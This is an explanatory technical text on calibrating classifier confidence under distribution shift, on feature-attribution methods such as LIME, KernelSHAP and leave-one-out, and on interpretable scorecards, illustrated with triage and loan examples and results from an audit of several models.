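The smallest model was well calibrated on ordinary sentence pairs, with an ECE of 0.037, but its ECE was 0.213 on HANS. Its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 66.3% while its average confidence rose from 0.848 to 0.876, so the drop in accuracy could not have been detected from the confidences alone.

Delaunay then applied temperature scaling, which reduced the ECE on HANS to 0.042. To avoid testing on the items used for fitting, Delaunay divided them into five parts and recalibrated each with a temperature fitted on the other four. Fitting the temperature still required HANS items with known answers, because the right temperature depends on how far confidence exceeds accuracy, and nobody can calculate accuracy without the answers. A temperature fitted on the ordinary pairs would probably have changed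 little, since the model was hardly overconfident on them. Recalibration only made the model less confident, and a third of its answers on HANS remained wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested the effect of fitting a temperature on the wrong data. For models that classify satellite images, it fitted the temperature on clear images and applied it to images with simulated cloud. Under moderate cloud, one group of models had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Under heavier cloud, temperature scaling made the ECE worse but improved log loss, so whether it seemed to work could depend on which measure a developer chose.

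The miscalibration can be much larger. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a small classifier trained to predict whether a video model had seen enough of a clip to answer a question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. With the old cutoff, it was right only 13.8% of the time on that benchmark. A cutoff chosen on the new data raised this to 86.8%, barely more than the 86.2% that reversing every original decision would have given.

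One can sometimes correct for a shift without new labels, if one knows what kind of shift it is. Suppose a clinic sees more elderly patients than the hospital that supplied the labelled cases, but elderly patients with the same notes are equally likely to be urgent in both places. Giving the hospital's elderly patients more weight can then stand in for labels from the clinic. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the two conditions: the relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, and the old data must cover the kinds of input in the new data. If the hospital treated no children, no weighting will help with the clinic's children. A set of ordinary sentence pairs with very few HANS-style traps has the same coverage problem.

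The proportion of each class can also shift. Some methods estimate the new proportions from the model's own decisions, but *Have I Seen Enough?* points out that this fails when the cutoff behind those decisions is broken. The paper's own correction used labels. It helped when the proportions had changed but made accuracy slightly worse when they had not, and a user without labels may not know whether they have changed.

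*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) offers a way to correct confidence without labels for models that classify the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social network. The correction is only as reliable as its estimate of the model's accuracy on the new data. This is a serious weakness because accuracy estimates that rely on the model's confidence also get worse when the data change, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

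Larger models tend to do better, according to the same review. Delaunay's results mostly agree, with Tev1-4B having an ECE of 0.030 on HANS, against 0.213 for the smaller model in the same family. But Nimble-9B, from another developer, had an ECE of 0.087, so training matters as well as size. Typing errors harmed calibration less than HANS did. When Delaunay added them to 20% of the longer words in the ordinary pairs, the smallest model changed 17% of its answers, but its ECE rose by only 0.03, which could be due to chance.

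### Confidence from a language model

A general-purpose language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. To use it as a classifier, one can label the options A, B and C and rescale the probabilities of those three tokens to add up to 1. Or one can ask the model to write down how confident it is.

A token probability is the probability of a piece of text, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. When a model answers in free text, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability of one diagnosis. Longer answers also get lower probabilities because the token probabilities are multiplied, so four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common correction, which in this case takes the fourth root of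 the product and returns 0.9. The result is a typical probability per token, which still needs to be checked against accuracy.

A written "80%" is further removed from a probability, because it is itself a string of tokens. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that language models are not normally trained explicitly to state their confidence. It trains them to do so with an adapted proper score, under which a model with a two-thirds chance of being right does best by writing "67%". Written confidence can also be combined with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the confidences that the ten possible first decimal digits stand for, weighting each by the probability the model gives that digit. If the model gives 0.5 each to "8" and "9", which stand for 0.85 and 0.95, the result is 0.90.

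Delaunay compared written-out probabilities with token probabilities in Gemma4-8B, a general-purpose model from Google. The written-out runs used 150 items per data set, and the token runs used 300.

| Data set | Written out: accuracy | Written out: ECE | Token: accuracy | Token: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.853 | 0.045 | 0.687 | 0.286 |
| HANS | 0.540 | 0.378 | 0.810 | 0.144 |
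| Triage notes | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

Token probabilities look far better calibrated than written-out confidences on HANS and far worse on ordinary pairs, but in both cases the method with the lower ECE also gave more accurate answers. On HANS, the written-out answers were right 27 percentage points less often, which is enough by itself to account for the 0.234 difference in ECE. Delaunay attributes the poor token results on ordinary pairs to a bias towards particular option letters. Only the triage notes allow a fair comparison of the confidences, because nearly all the answers were right under both methods. Token probabilities were clearly better calibrated there, while the written-out confidences were too low, averaging about 0.86 for answers that were always right.

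Other studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two had similar ECEs, with that of stated confidence often slightly lower. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated ones, which were often multiples of 5%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters), when simply asked for a percentage, stated close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

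*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers one reason for the disagreement. Even for identical answers, which kind of confidence looks better can change with the method of comparison. So a developer who wants to display either kind should test that kind with the prompt and model actually in use. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that either kind can be well calibrated while the other is not, so a good result for token probabilities is no evidence that the percentage the model writes for its users is calibrated.

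Training improves calibration, but models remain less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* fine-tuned models to state better confidences, then had them answer each question several times and averaged the confidences given with the most common answer. Fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones, which is still slightly higher than the ECE on familiar ones before training.

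### Two questions in one request

Users of the fast classifiers can save time by sending several questions about the same text at once. Delaunay tested whether this changes the answers, using one question that asked the model to choose among options, such as the three triage levels, and a related yes/no question, such as whether the patient needed immediate care. For the smallest model, sending both together reversed 11.7% of the yes/no answers across 900 items. On the ordinary sentence pairs, their accuracy fell from 92.0% to 82.7%.

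The models read a request from beginning to end, so an earlier question can affect a later one, but not the reverse. In a test on 450 items, the smallest model reversed 22.4% of its yes/no answers when the yes/no question came second and 0.9% when it came first. The rate was also 0.9% when Delaunay replaced the related question with "Is the text written in English?", so the length of the request did not cause the reversals.

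Larger models do not reliably reverse fewer answers. Tev1-4B reversed almost none, but Clef-27B, the largest, reversed 16.9% of its yes/no answers. Gemma4-8B reversed 41% when it wrote out its probabilities. Reordering the options within a single question can also change a model's choice. Shuffling them changed 11.1% of the smallest model's choices, though none of Clef-Flash-9B's.

Calling 0.896 the model's confidence about a patient is therefore misleading, because the number depends on the whole request, including the wording, the order of the options and any earlier questions. Almeida claims that Jev returns similar answers for similar inputs, but Delaunay's audit did not include Jev, so it can't confirm or refute this. Delaunay recommends asking safety-critical questions on their own, or first when that is impractical. A hospital that measured calibration with one question per request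 would have to measure it again before adding a second.

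## Attributing a decision to a few features after the fact

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values are ways to look for the reasons behind a probability by rerunning the classifier on altered notes, without seeing inside the model. They differ in which features they remove and in how they turn the resulting probabilities into one number per feature.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out deletes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls:

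LOO_i = v(F) − v(F without i).

F is the set of all M features in the note, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S remain. The method calls the model M + 1 times, once for the full note and once for each deletion.

In the invented note with low blood pressure and a seizure, deleting either sign lowers the "either" model's probability from 0.99 to 0.97, so each sign gets 0.02. In the "both" model, each gets 0.97. These values correctly describe the effect of deleting one sign, but they don't divide up the output. Deleting both signs lowers each model's probability by 0.97, whereas the leave-one-out values add up to 0.04 for the "either" model and 1.94 for the "both" model. A nurse who saw 0.02 beside each sign might conclude that neither mattered, although the model would not classify the patient as urgent if both were missing.

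### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME deletes random groups of features, runs the classifier on each altered note, and fits a simple model to the results. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

Here f is the classifier, L measures how badly g matches it near the original note x, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. In the usual version g is linear, with one coefficient per feature, and

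L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

The sum runs over the altered notes z. D is the distance between the altered note and the original, and σ sets how quickly a note's weight falls as that distance grows. LIME returns the coefficients of g as the attributions.

This method calls the model once for each altered note. Using 5,000 altered inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

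The invented note has only four versions, so LIME can use them all. Suppose each deleted sign halves a note's weight, so the full note has a weight of 1, each note with one sign 0.5 and the blank note 0.25. Without a complexity penalty, the best fit gives each sign a coefficient of 0.33 in the "either" model and 0.65 in the "both" model.

These values depend heavily on σ, so the choice of σ determines how different the two models look. When σ is very small, only the nearest notes count, and the attributions approach the leave-one-out values of 0.02 and 0.97. When σ is very large, all four notes count equally, and each sign gets 0.485 in both models.

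A linear fit can also incorrectly predict the output it is meant to explain. For the "either" model, the fit above predicts 1.09 for the full note, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear. They suggest measuring how well the explanation matches the model's outputs on the altered notes and showing the result to the user.

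LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

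Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a note, start with a blank note and add the features back in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it arrives, taken over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

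In the "either" model, the sign added first raises the probability by 0.95 and the other raises it by 0.02. Each sign is added first in half of the orders, so each gets (0.95 + 0.02)/2 = 0.485. In the "both" model, the first sign adds nothing and the second adds 0.97, so each sign again gets 0.485.

Shapley values alone therefore can't be used to distinguish the two models, and more computing would not help. Both models' outputs go from 0.02 on the blank note to 0.99 on the full one, and the signs are interchangeable in both. Any method that divides the whole difference among the features and gives interchangeable features equal credit must give each sign 0.485.

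In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue for Shapley values by showing that only Shapley values have local accuracy, missingness and consistency among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects. Local accuracy means that the attributions plus the output for the blank note equal the output for the full note. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

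Calculating them exactly takes 2^M model calls. A 40-word note would need about 1.1 trillion calls, which would take the fastest model in Delaunay's audit about 870 years at its peak rate of 40 requests a second.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights. An altered note that keeps k of the M features gets the weight

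(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With ten features, a note that keeps one or nine of them gets 0.1, and a note that keeps five gets about 0.0014. Notes with nearly everything or nearly nothing left show most clearly what a single feature does. The blank and full notes get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match them exactly. In practice, according to *shapr* (2025), which documents a software package for these calculations, a large constant such as a million can stand in for infinity.

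Because LIME and KernelSHAP both fit weighted linear models, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats them as versions of one procedure that differ in how they alter the input and weight the results. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that replacing LIME's usual weights with KernelSHAP's significantly changed how much credit each feature received for non-linear effects.

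Delaunay compared the methods on the planted code words, counting only cases in which a model obeyed the rule. When either of two words was enough, planted words made up 71.4% of the top two words from leave-one-out, 89.3% from LIME and 100% from KernelSHAP. When any one of three words was enough, they made up 64.3%, 57.1% and 100% of the top three, respectively. When both of two words were necessary, leave-one-out found every planted word. KernelSHAP's advantage therefore appears where causes are redundant, which is common in medical notes because a very sick patient often has several alarming signs.

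KernelSHAP used up to 512 model calls per note in the audit. These calls took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models, about 15 seconds with a general-purpose language model's token probabilities, and 4 to 41 minutes when that model wrote out its answers.

Gradient methods avoid deletions but need access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes as a feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a comparison input to the real one, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. As with Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs, so each sign would get 0.485 in any version of the two models that treats the signs alike. The method suits numbers better than words, because no word lies halfway between "seizing"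 and a blank. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give a fixed response to a trigger word. In the version that responded most reliably, leave-one-out gave the trigger all the attribution, while integrated gradients gave it only 4%.

### Interactions between features

The missing information about the two models is how the effect of one sign depends on the other. The pairwise interaction measures this:

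I(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

The interaction between A and B is the effect of adding A when B is present minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. For the "either" model it is 0.99 − 0.97 − 0.97 + 0.02 = −0.93, and for the "both" model it is 0.99 − 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.97. A negative interaction means the features can partly replace each other, a positive one means they work better together, and zero means their effects add up.

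With more than two features, the interaction between A and B can depend on what else is in the note, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over the possible combinations of other features. A 40-word note has 780 pairs of words. Delaunay saved time by testing only the few words with the largest attributions, which took at most 64 model calls. This shortcut can't find an interaction between words whose attributions were too small for them to be selected.

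Averaging over combinations of the other words was essential when any one of three planted words was enough to produce a high output. A simpler calculation that deleted one or two words from the full note identified this rule in only 3.6% of cases, because the third word kept the output high even without the other two. The Shapley interaction index, which does this averaging, identified the rule in 57.1% of cases using probabilities and 89.3% using log-odds.

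### Probability or log-odds

The output v can be a probability or its log-odds, and the choice changes the attributions. Deleting one sign in the "either" model lowers the probability by only 0.02 but lowers the log-odds by about 1.1 (from 4.6 to 3.5).

| Attribution of each sign | "Either", probability | "Both", probability | "Either", log-odds | "Both", log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 8.49 |
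| LIME, with the weights above | 0.33 | 0.65 | 3.20 | 5.66 |
| Shapley | 0.485 | 0.485 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Interaction between the signs | −0.93 | 0.97 | −6.25 | 8.49 |

Log-odds make the loss visible, but they don't solve the problem of redundant causes. Leave-one-out still accounts for only 2.2 of the 8.5 that the two signs together add to the "either" model's log-odds, and Shapley values still can't distinguish between the models.

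Probability is the right scale for questions about the displayed probability, such as how far 99% would fall without the blood pressure reading or whether the patient would drop below a cutoff. Log-odds are better for comparing pieces of evidence when the model is nearly certain. Many classifiers add up evidence and then convert the total to a probability, and this conversion can create interactions that were not in the sum. Suppose each sign adds 4.24 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present. One sign then gives a probability of 0.59, and both give 0.99. The interaction is zero in log-odds but −0.16 in probability.

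However, log-odds exaggerate some differences that matter little in practice. Going from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than deleting a sign removes from the "either" model, yet both probabilities mean "almost certainly not urgent". This may explain why, when two planted words were both necessary, the interaction index identified the rule in 92% of cases using log-odds, compared with 100% using probabilities. Log-odds are also infinite at 0 and 1, so Delaunay limited probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Changing these limits tenfold in either direction hardly affected the rankings.

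Delaunay also deleted the top-ranked words from ordinary notes and sentence pairs. Deleting the words ranked highest by the log-odds version of KernelSHAP lowered the log-odds significantly more, but there was no significant difference in how far the probability fell. A method based on log-odds should do well on a test that measures log-odds, so this result doesn't make it the better choice for everyone.

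### What stands in for a missing feature

Someone has to decide what counts as removing a feature. Software can delete a word from a note, but a loan model usually needs a number in the income field, so the software has to fill in another value, called the baseline. Lee and colleagues use heart rate to show how a baseline can mislead. If the baseline is 0, a patient whose heart has stopped gets an attribution of 0 for heart rate, because replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing.

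Software can average over values from other patients instead of using one fixed value. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to do this. The interventional approach draws the missing value without regard to the remaining features, while the conditional approach draws it from patients who resemble this one in those features. The two approaches agree when the features are independent, but otherwise they can give different Shapley values.

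For example, suppose a model outputs 0.9 if blood pressure is low and 0.1 if it isn't, and ignores pulse. Half of all patients have low blood pressure, half have a fast pulse, and the two signs agree in 90% of patients. For a patient with both signs, the interventional approach gives blood pressure 0.40 and pulse 0. With the conditional approach, knowing only that the pulse is fast raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.82, because it makes low blood pressure likely. Blood pressure then gets 0.24 and pulse gets 0.16, even though the model doesn't use pulse.

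Interventional values better show what the model used, but computing them requires running the model on combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur in real patients. Lundberg and Lee define their values conditionally but offer an approximation that assumes the features are independent, so it may not be clear which kind of value a screen labeled "SHAP" shows.

### Making the list short

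These methods return a number for every word. An L1 penalty can shorten the list by adding λ Σ |w_i| to the quantity LIME minimises, where w_i is the coefficient of feature i and λ sets the penalty's strength. This pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use the penalty only to choose K features, then refit their coefficients without it.

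The penalty can make LIME's attributions either more or less accurate. Lee and colleagues tested LIME on small networks they had built by hand, so they knew what the attributions should be. The penalty raised LIME's average squared error from 0.000 to 0.005 on a plain weighted sum of features, but lowered it from 0.179 to 0.092 on a network in which some features cancelled others.

Software can also keep the k largest attributions and drop the rest, but then the numbers shown no longer add up to the output. If a screen shows only A for the "either" model, with its Shapley value of 0.485, the reader can account for only 0.02 + 0.485 = 0.505 of the model's output of 0.99. A line reading "all other features: 0.485" would fix the sum. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the decision had two main causes or fifty small ones.

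Another approach is to find the smallest set of features that keeps the output above some level, say 0.95. For the "both" model this is A and B. For the "either" model it is A alone or B alone, and the software picks one arbitrarily. The result is short and shows the nurse what is enough for the decision, but it leaves out any other set that would also have been enough. Checking every set takes up to 2^M calls. Deleting features one at a time for as long as the output stays high enough takes fewer calls, but may miss the smallest set.

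Grouping features shortens the list before the calculation starts. LIME treats an image as a few dozen patches instead of thousands of pixels, and a text method can treat whole words or sentences as units. If A and B form one group, the group gets 0.97 in both models, so grouping keeps the total but hides how A and B interact. Some causes don't fit into any group, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches can't show that the colour of the whole picture was responsible.

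Short lists are especially unstable when features are correlated. Two versions of a hospital's model might be equally accurate, with one relying mainly on blood pressure and the other on pulse. If the hospital switched from the first to the second, a list of only one feature would change from blood pressure to pulse, even if almost all the decisions stayed the same.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking that orders every pair of features can avoid this problem. A faithful ranking must put blood pressure first for one version and pulse first for the other, while a stable ranking must use the same order for both. The theorem applies only if equally good models differ in which feature they rely on more, which is likely when the features are correlated. How unevenly two correlated features share the credit depends on the kind of model. For gradient-boosted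 trees, the preprint derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, though it adjusts the formula to fit experiments. At ρ = 0.9, the unadjusted ratio is about 5 to 1. In a linear model trained with an L1 penalty, one feature can get all the credit.

### Sampling noise

LIME and KernelSHAP usually test only a small share of the possible deletions, so a second run with different random choices can give different attributions. But according to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), earlier work showed that KernelSHAP's estimates approach the true Shapley values as the sample grows, and each altered note helps to estimate every feature's value at once.

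Delaunay checked how quickly this happens on ten inputs by comparing smaller samples with a sample of 1,024 altered notes. For questions with several options, KernelSHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with the large-sample ranking at 128 notes and 0.84 at 512. At 512 notes, 84% of the words in the top fifth were the same. The large-sample ranking is itself an estimate, and ten inputs are very few. Still, a two-word list could easily change between runs if its second and third candidates are nearly tied. An interval around each attribution would show when this is likely.

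The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that noise can matter more than the choice of method. In a hand-built network that required several conditions to hold at once, KernelSHAP had an average squared error of 0.355, against 0.010 for a method that samples orders of arrival. Too small a sample seems a likelier cause than the one Lee and colleagues suggest, which is that methods based on linear fits struggle with non-linear models. Their explanation can't be complete, because KernelSHAP's linear fit gives exact Shapley values when it includes every possible deletion, however non-linear the model is. The ten features have only 1,024 combinations, so the software could have tried them all.

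### When methods disagree

For the seizing patient in Delaunay's audit, leave-one-out ranked "seizing" first and the "40" from her blood pressure second. KernelSHAP ranked "seizing" first (0.27) and "emergency" second (0.22), followed by "clammy", "continuously" and "insists". The word "emergency" comes from "presents to the emergency department", which could be true of any patient there. A template that turned the top two words into a sentence would mention low blood pressure with leave-one-out and the name of the department with KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP also counted "insists", from a sentence about a relative who wanted her to be seen first, as evidence for immediate care (0.05), while LIME counted it slightly against (−0.01).

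Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers could not be compared between methods. They cared whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

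Krishna and colleagues defined measures of these concerns. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the common features that have the same position in both. For the seizing patient, the five-word lists for leave-one-out and KernelSHAP share only "seizing" and "emergency", so feature agreement is 0.4. Only "seizing" has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.2.

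Krishna and colleagues applied such measures to six explanation methods, four data sets and eight models, and found that disagreement between explanations was common across types of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

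*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier itself so that explanation methods agree more. This may help people who use the explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly on the "either" and "both" models, yet neither method distinguishes the two models. Some disagreement is also harmless. Leave-one-out gives a sign 0.02 and Shapley values give it 0.485, and both are correct because they measure different things.

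### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods can fail to show what would happen if a feature changed a little, which is one of the questions people most often ask. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the comparison inputs. When a model adds up separate functions of its features, a linear method bases each feature's attribution on that feature's function alone.

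To see how the proof works, suppose a loan applicant earns $40,000, the comparison income is $20,000, and only income affects the output. Two models both predict a repayment probability of 0.4 at $20,000 and 0.6 at $40,000, so income gets an attribution of 0.2 in each. Near $40,000, however, the probability rises with income in one model and falls in the other. The applicant can't tell from the attribution whether earning slightly more would raise or lower her predicted probability of repayment.

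The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the comparison inputs lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the possible models can combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these conditions, no rule based only on the attribution can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. For example, if a rule is sure to recognise at least 80% of the models in which more income hurts, there is some model in which more income helps that the rule will wrongly flag at least 80% of the time.

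This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight real data sets. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether small changes to the feature mattered much. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

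The conditions exclude simple linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. They also exclude the invented note, because a sign that is either present or absent can't change slightly. The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out, because its values need not add up to a particular total.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find out. For the applicant's question, this means running the model once more with her income set to $41,000. This is harder when nobody knows yet which feature to ask about, but an attribution can at least suggest where to start.

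## Classifiers that decide from a few selected features

With LIME and Shapley values, people infer a classifier's reasons by changing the input and recording the output. Some classifiers use so few features, and use them so simply, that people can read the reasons directly from the calculation.

### Scorecards

A scorecard gives each feature a whole number of points and converts the total to a probability. Burgess published one in 1928 to predict parole violations, and doctors still use many. CHADS2 estimates the risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces its conversion table, in which the risk rises from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six.

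An invented card for emergency-room patients could give 3 points for a seizure, 2 for low blood pressure and 1 for being 65 or over. The log-odds of "urgent" are the score minus 3, which gives this table:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A 70-year-old who has had a seizure and has normal blood pressure scores 4 points, 3 for the seizure and 1 for age, which the card converts to a probability of 73%. The same points give both the reason and the confidence. A nurse can also see that without the seizure the probability would be 12%. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME without a penalty would all give the seizure 3 and age 1 on the log-odds scale, with absent signs as the baseline, because the score is a sum of the points.

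Calibration is easy to check too. The card has only seven possible outputs, so nobody has to choose bins. If 146 of 200 past patients with 4 points were urgent, the card's 73% is right for that group. But the probability for a score may still be wrong for subgroups. A seizure alone gives 3 points, and so does low blood pressure in someone aged 65 or over, so both groups get 50% even if one is urgent far more often.

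A card that adds points also cannot represent some models. In the "either" model, one sign raises the log-odds from −3.9 to 3.5. If each sign added that much, a patient with both would have log-odds of nearly 11 instead of 4.6. The card's designer can fix this by adding an item such as "at least one of the two signs", which makes the card longer.

### Choosing the points

Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches for the whole-number points that minimise

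(1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−y_i s_i)) + C₀ × (number of items on the card),

where y_i is 1 for an urgent patient and −1 for any other, and s_i is the patient's log-odds according to the card. The first part is the log loss, and the second makes every item earn its place. Because the points must be whole numbers, the search is slow. Ustun and Rudin gave it up to 20 minutes on each of six data sets, which was long enough to prove that the card was the best possible on two of them.

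The quicker, traditional way is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights to integers. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows that rounding can distort the model when an L1 penalty has already shrunk the weights. Weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes three features and gives the other three equal weight.

To avoid losing items, developers often scale the weights up before rounding, so that the largest becomes 5. This keeps the ranking of patients roughly intact but distorts the probabilities. If the largest weight was 1, scaling turns log-odds of 1 into 5, and a probability of 0.73 into 0.99. Ustun and Rudin tested this on records of people released from prison, using cards of at most five items to predict rearrest. The scaled and rounded card had an expected calibration error of 24.2%, against 2.4% for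 RiskSLIM. Yet the two cards ranked people almost equally well. When a person who was rearrested was paired with one who wasn't, the rearrested person scored higher in about 69% of pairs with the scaled card and 70% with RiskSLIM. Platt scaling improved the calibration of such cards, but it could not correct cards on which people with higher scores were sometimes less likely to be rearrested.

Simple rounding without scaling failed differently on a data set of telemarketing calls. It removed every item from the card, which then gave everybody an 11.9% chance of opening an account. The card was almost perfectly calibrated, since 11.3% of them opened one, but it had no items left to serve as reasons for a prediction.

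Liu and colleagues avoid the scaling problem by dividing the total by a multiplier m before converting it to a probability. m works like the temperature in temperature scaling, except that their method chooses it together with the points. At m = 2, the 70-year-old with a seizure would still have 4 points, but the probability would be 62%.

The method also returns many cards that perform about equally well. Two of them predict whether a breast lesion is malignant, and on test data they ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one in 85.3% and 85.9% of pairs. For a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion that has a well-defined margin, one card subtracts 2 points for the shape and 5 for the margin, and puts her risk at 6.0%. The other subtracts 5 for the margin, adds 1 for her age, doesn't use the shape, and puts her risk at 9.7%. The oval shape is therefore a reason for only the first card's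 estimate. A scorecard shows exactly which features the model used, but a card with different features may perform about as well on the same data.

### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that interpretability does not necessarily come at the expense of accuracy, and that a smooth trade-off between them is unusual when the features are meaningful. In recent benchmarks on tabular data, plain linear models are usually less accurate than more complicated ones, though the gap varies greatly.

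*TabAbax* (2026) compares 41 methods on 98 classification data sets using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Tuned linear models score 948, tuned CatBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) scores 1,169, and the best pretrained model scores 1,405. A gap of 400 points means the stronger method should win ten times out of eleven (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, *TabArena*, 2025). By that formula, the linear model should lose to CatBoost on about 78% of data sets and to the best pretrained model on about 93%.

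Elo counts wins but doesn't measure their size. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, on seven data sets. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost, another tree method, on three of them and was 0.15 to 0.62 behind on the other four. In *TabAbax*, linear models have about the same average rank as random forests but a much better harmonic mean rank (16.6 against 22.0), which means they finish near the top more often. Linear models seem to do very well on some problems and badly on others.

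Interactions between features explain part of this. A generalised additive model replaces each feature's points with a curve but still adds the results. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), these models stay competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small data sets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on combinations of many features.

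Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 two-class data sets and found no stable ranking. The size of a data set, its class balance and how close it was to linear did not reliably predict which classifier would perform best. They included no black-box models, but they cite earlier work on additive models that found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

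I think Rudin is right about the word "necessary" and that the benchmarks reflect the typical case. None of these comparisons restricted the linear models to five items, so a short card could lose more accuracy. But a hospital can add a better feature, whereas a benchmark's features are fixed. The practical answer is to fit both kinds of model to the same data and measure how much less accurate the card is.

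### Selecting words before predicting

A card with one item per word would work poorly for free text, because different notes describe the same condition in different words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits the classifier into two neural networks. A selector takes the whole text as input and keeps a few words, called the rationale. A predictor then uses only those words to make the prediction.

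Nobody tells the selector which words to keep. It learns from the correct answers alone, by minimising the average of

(prediction − answer)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|.

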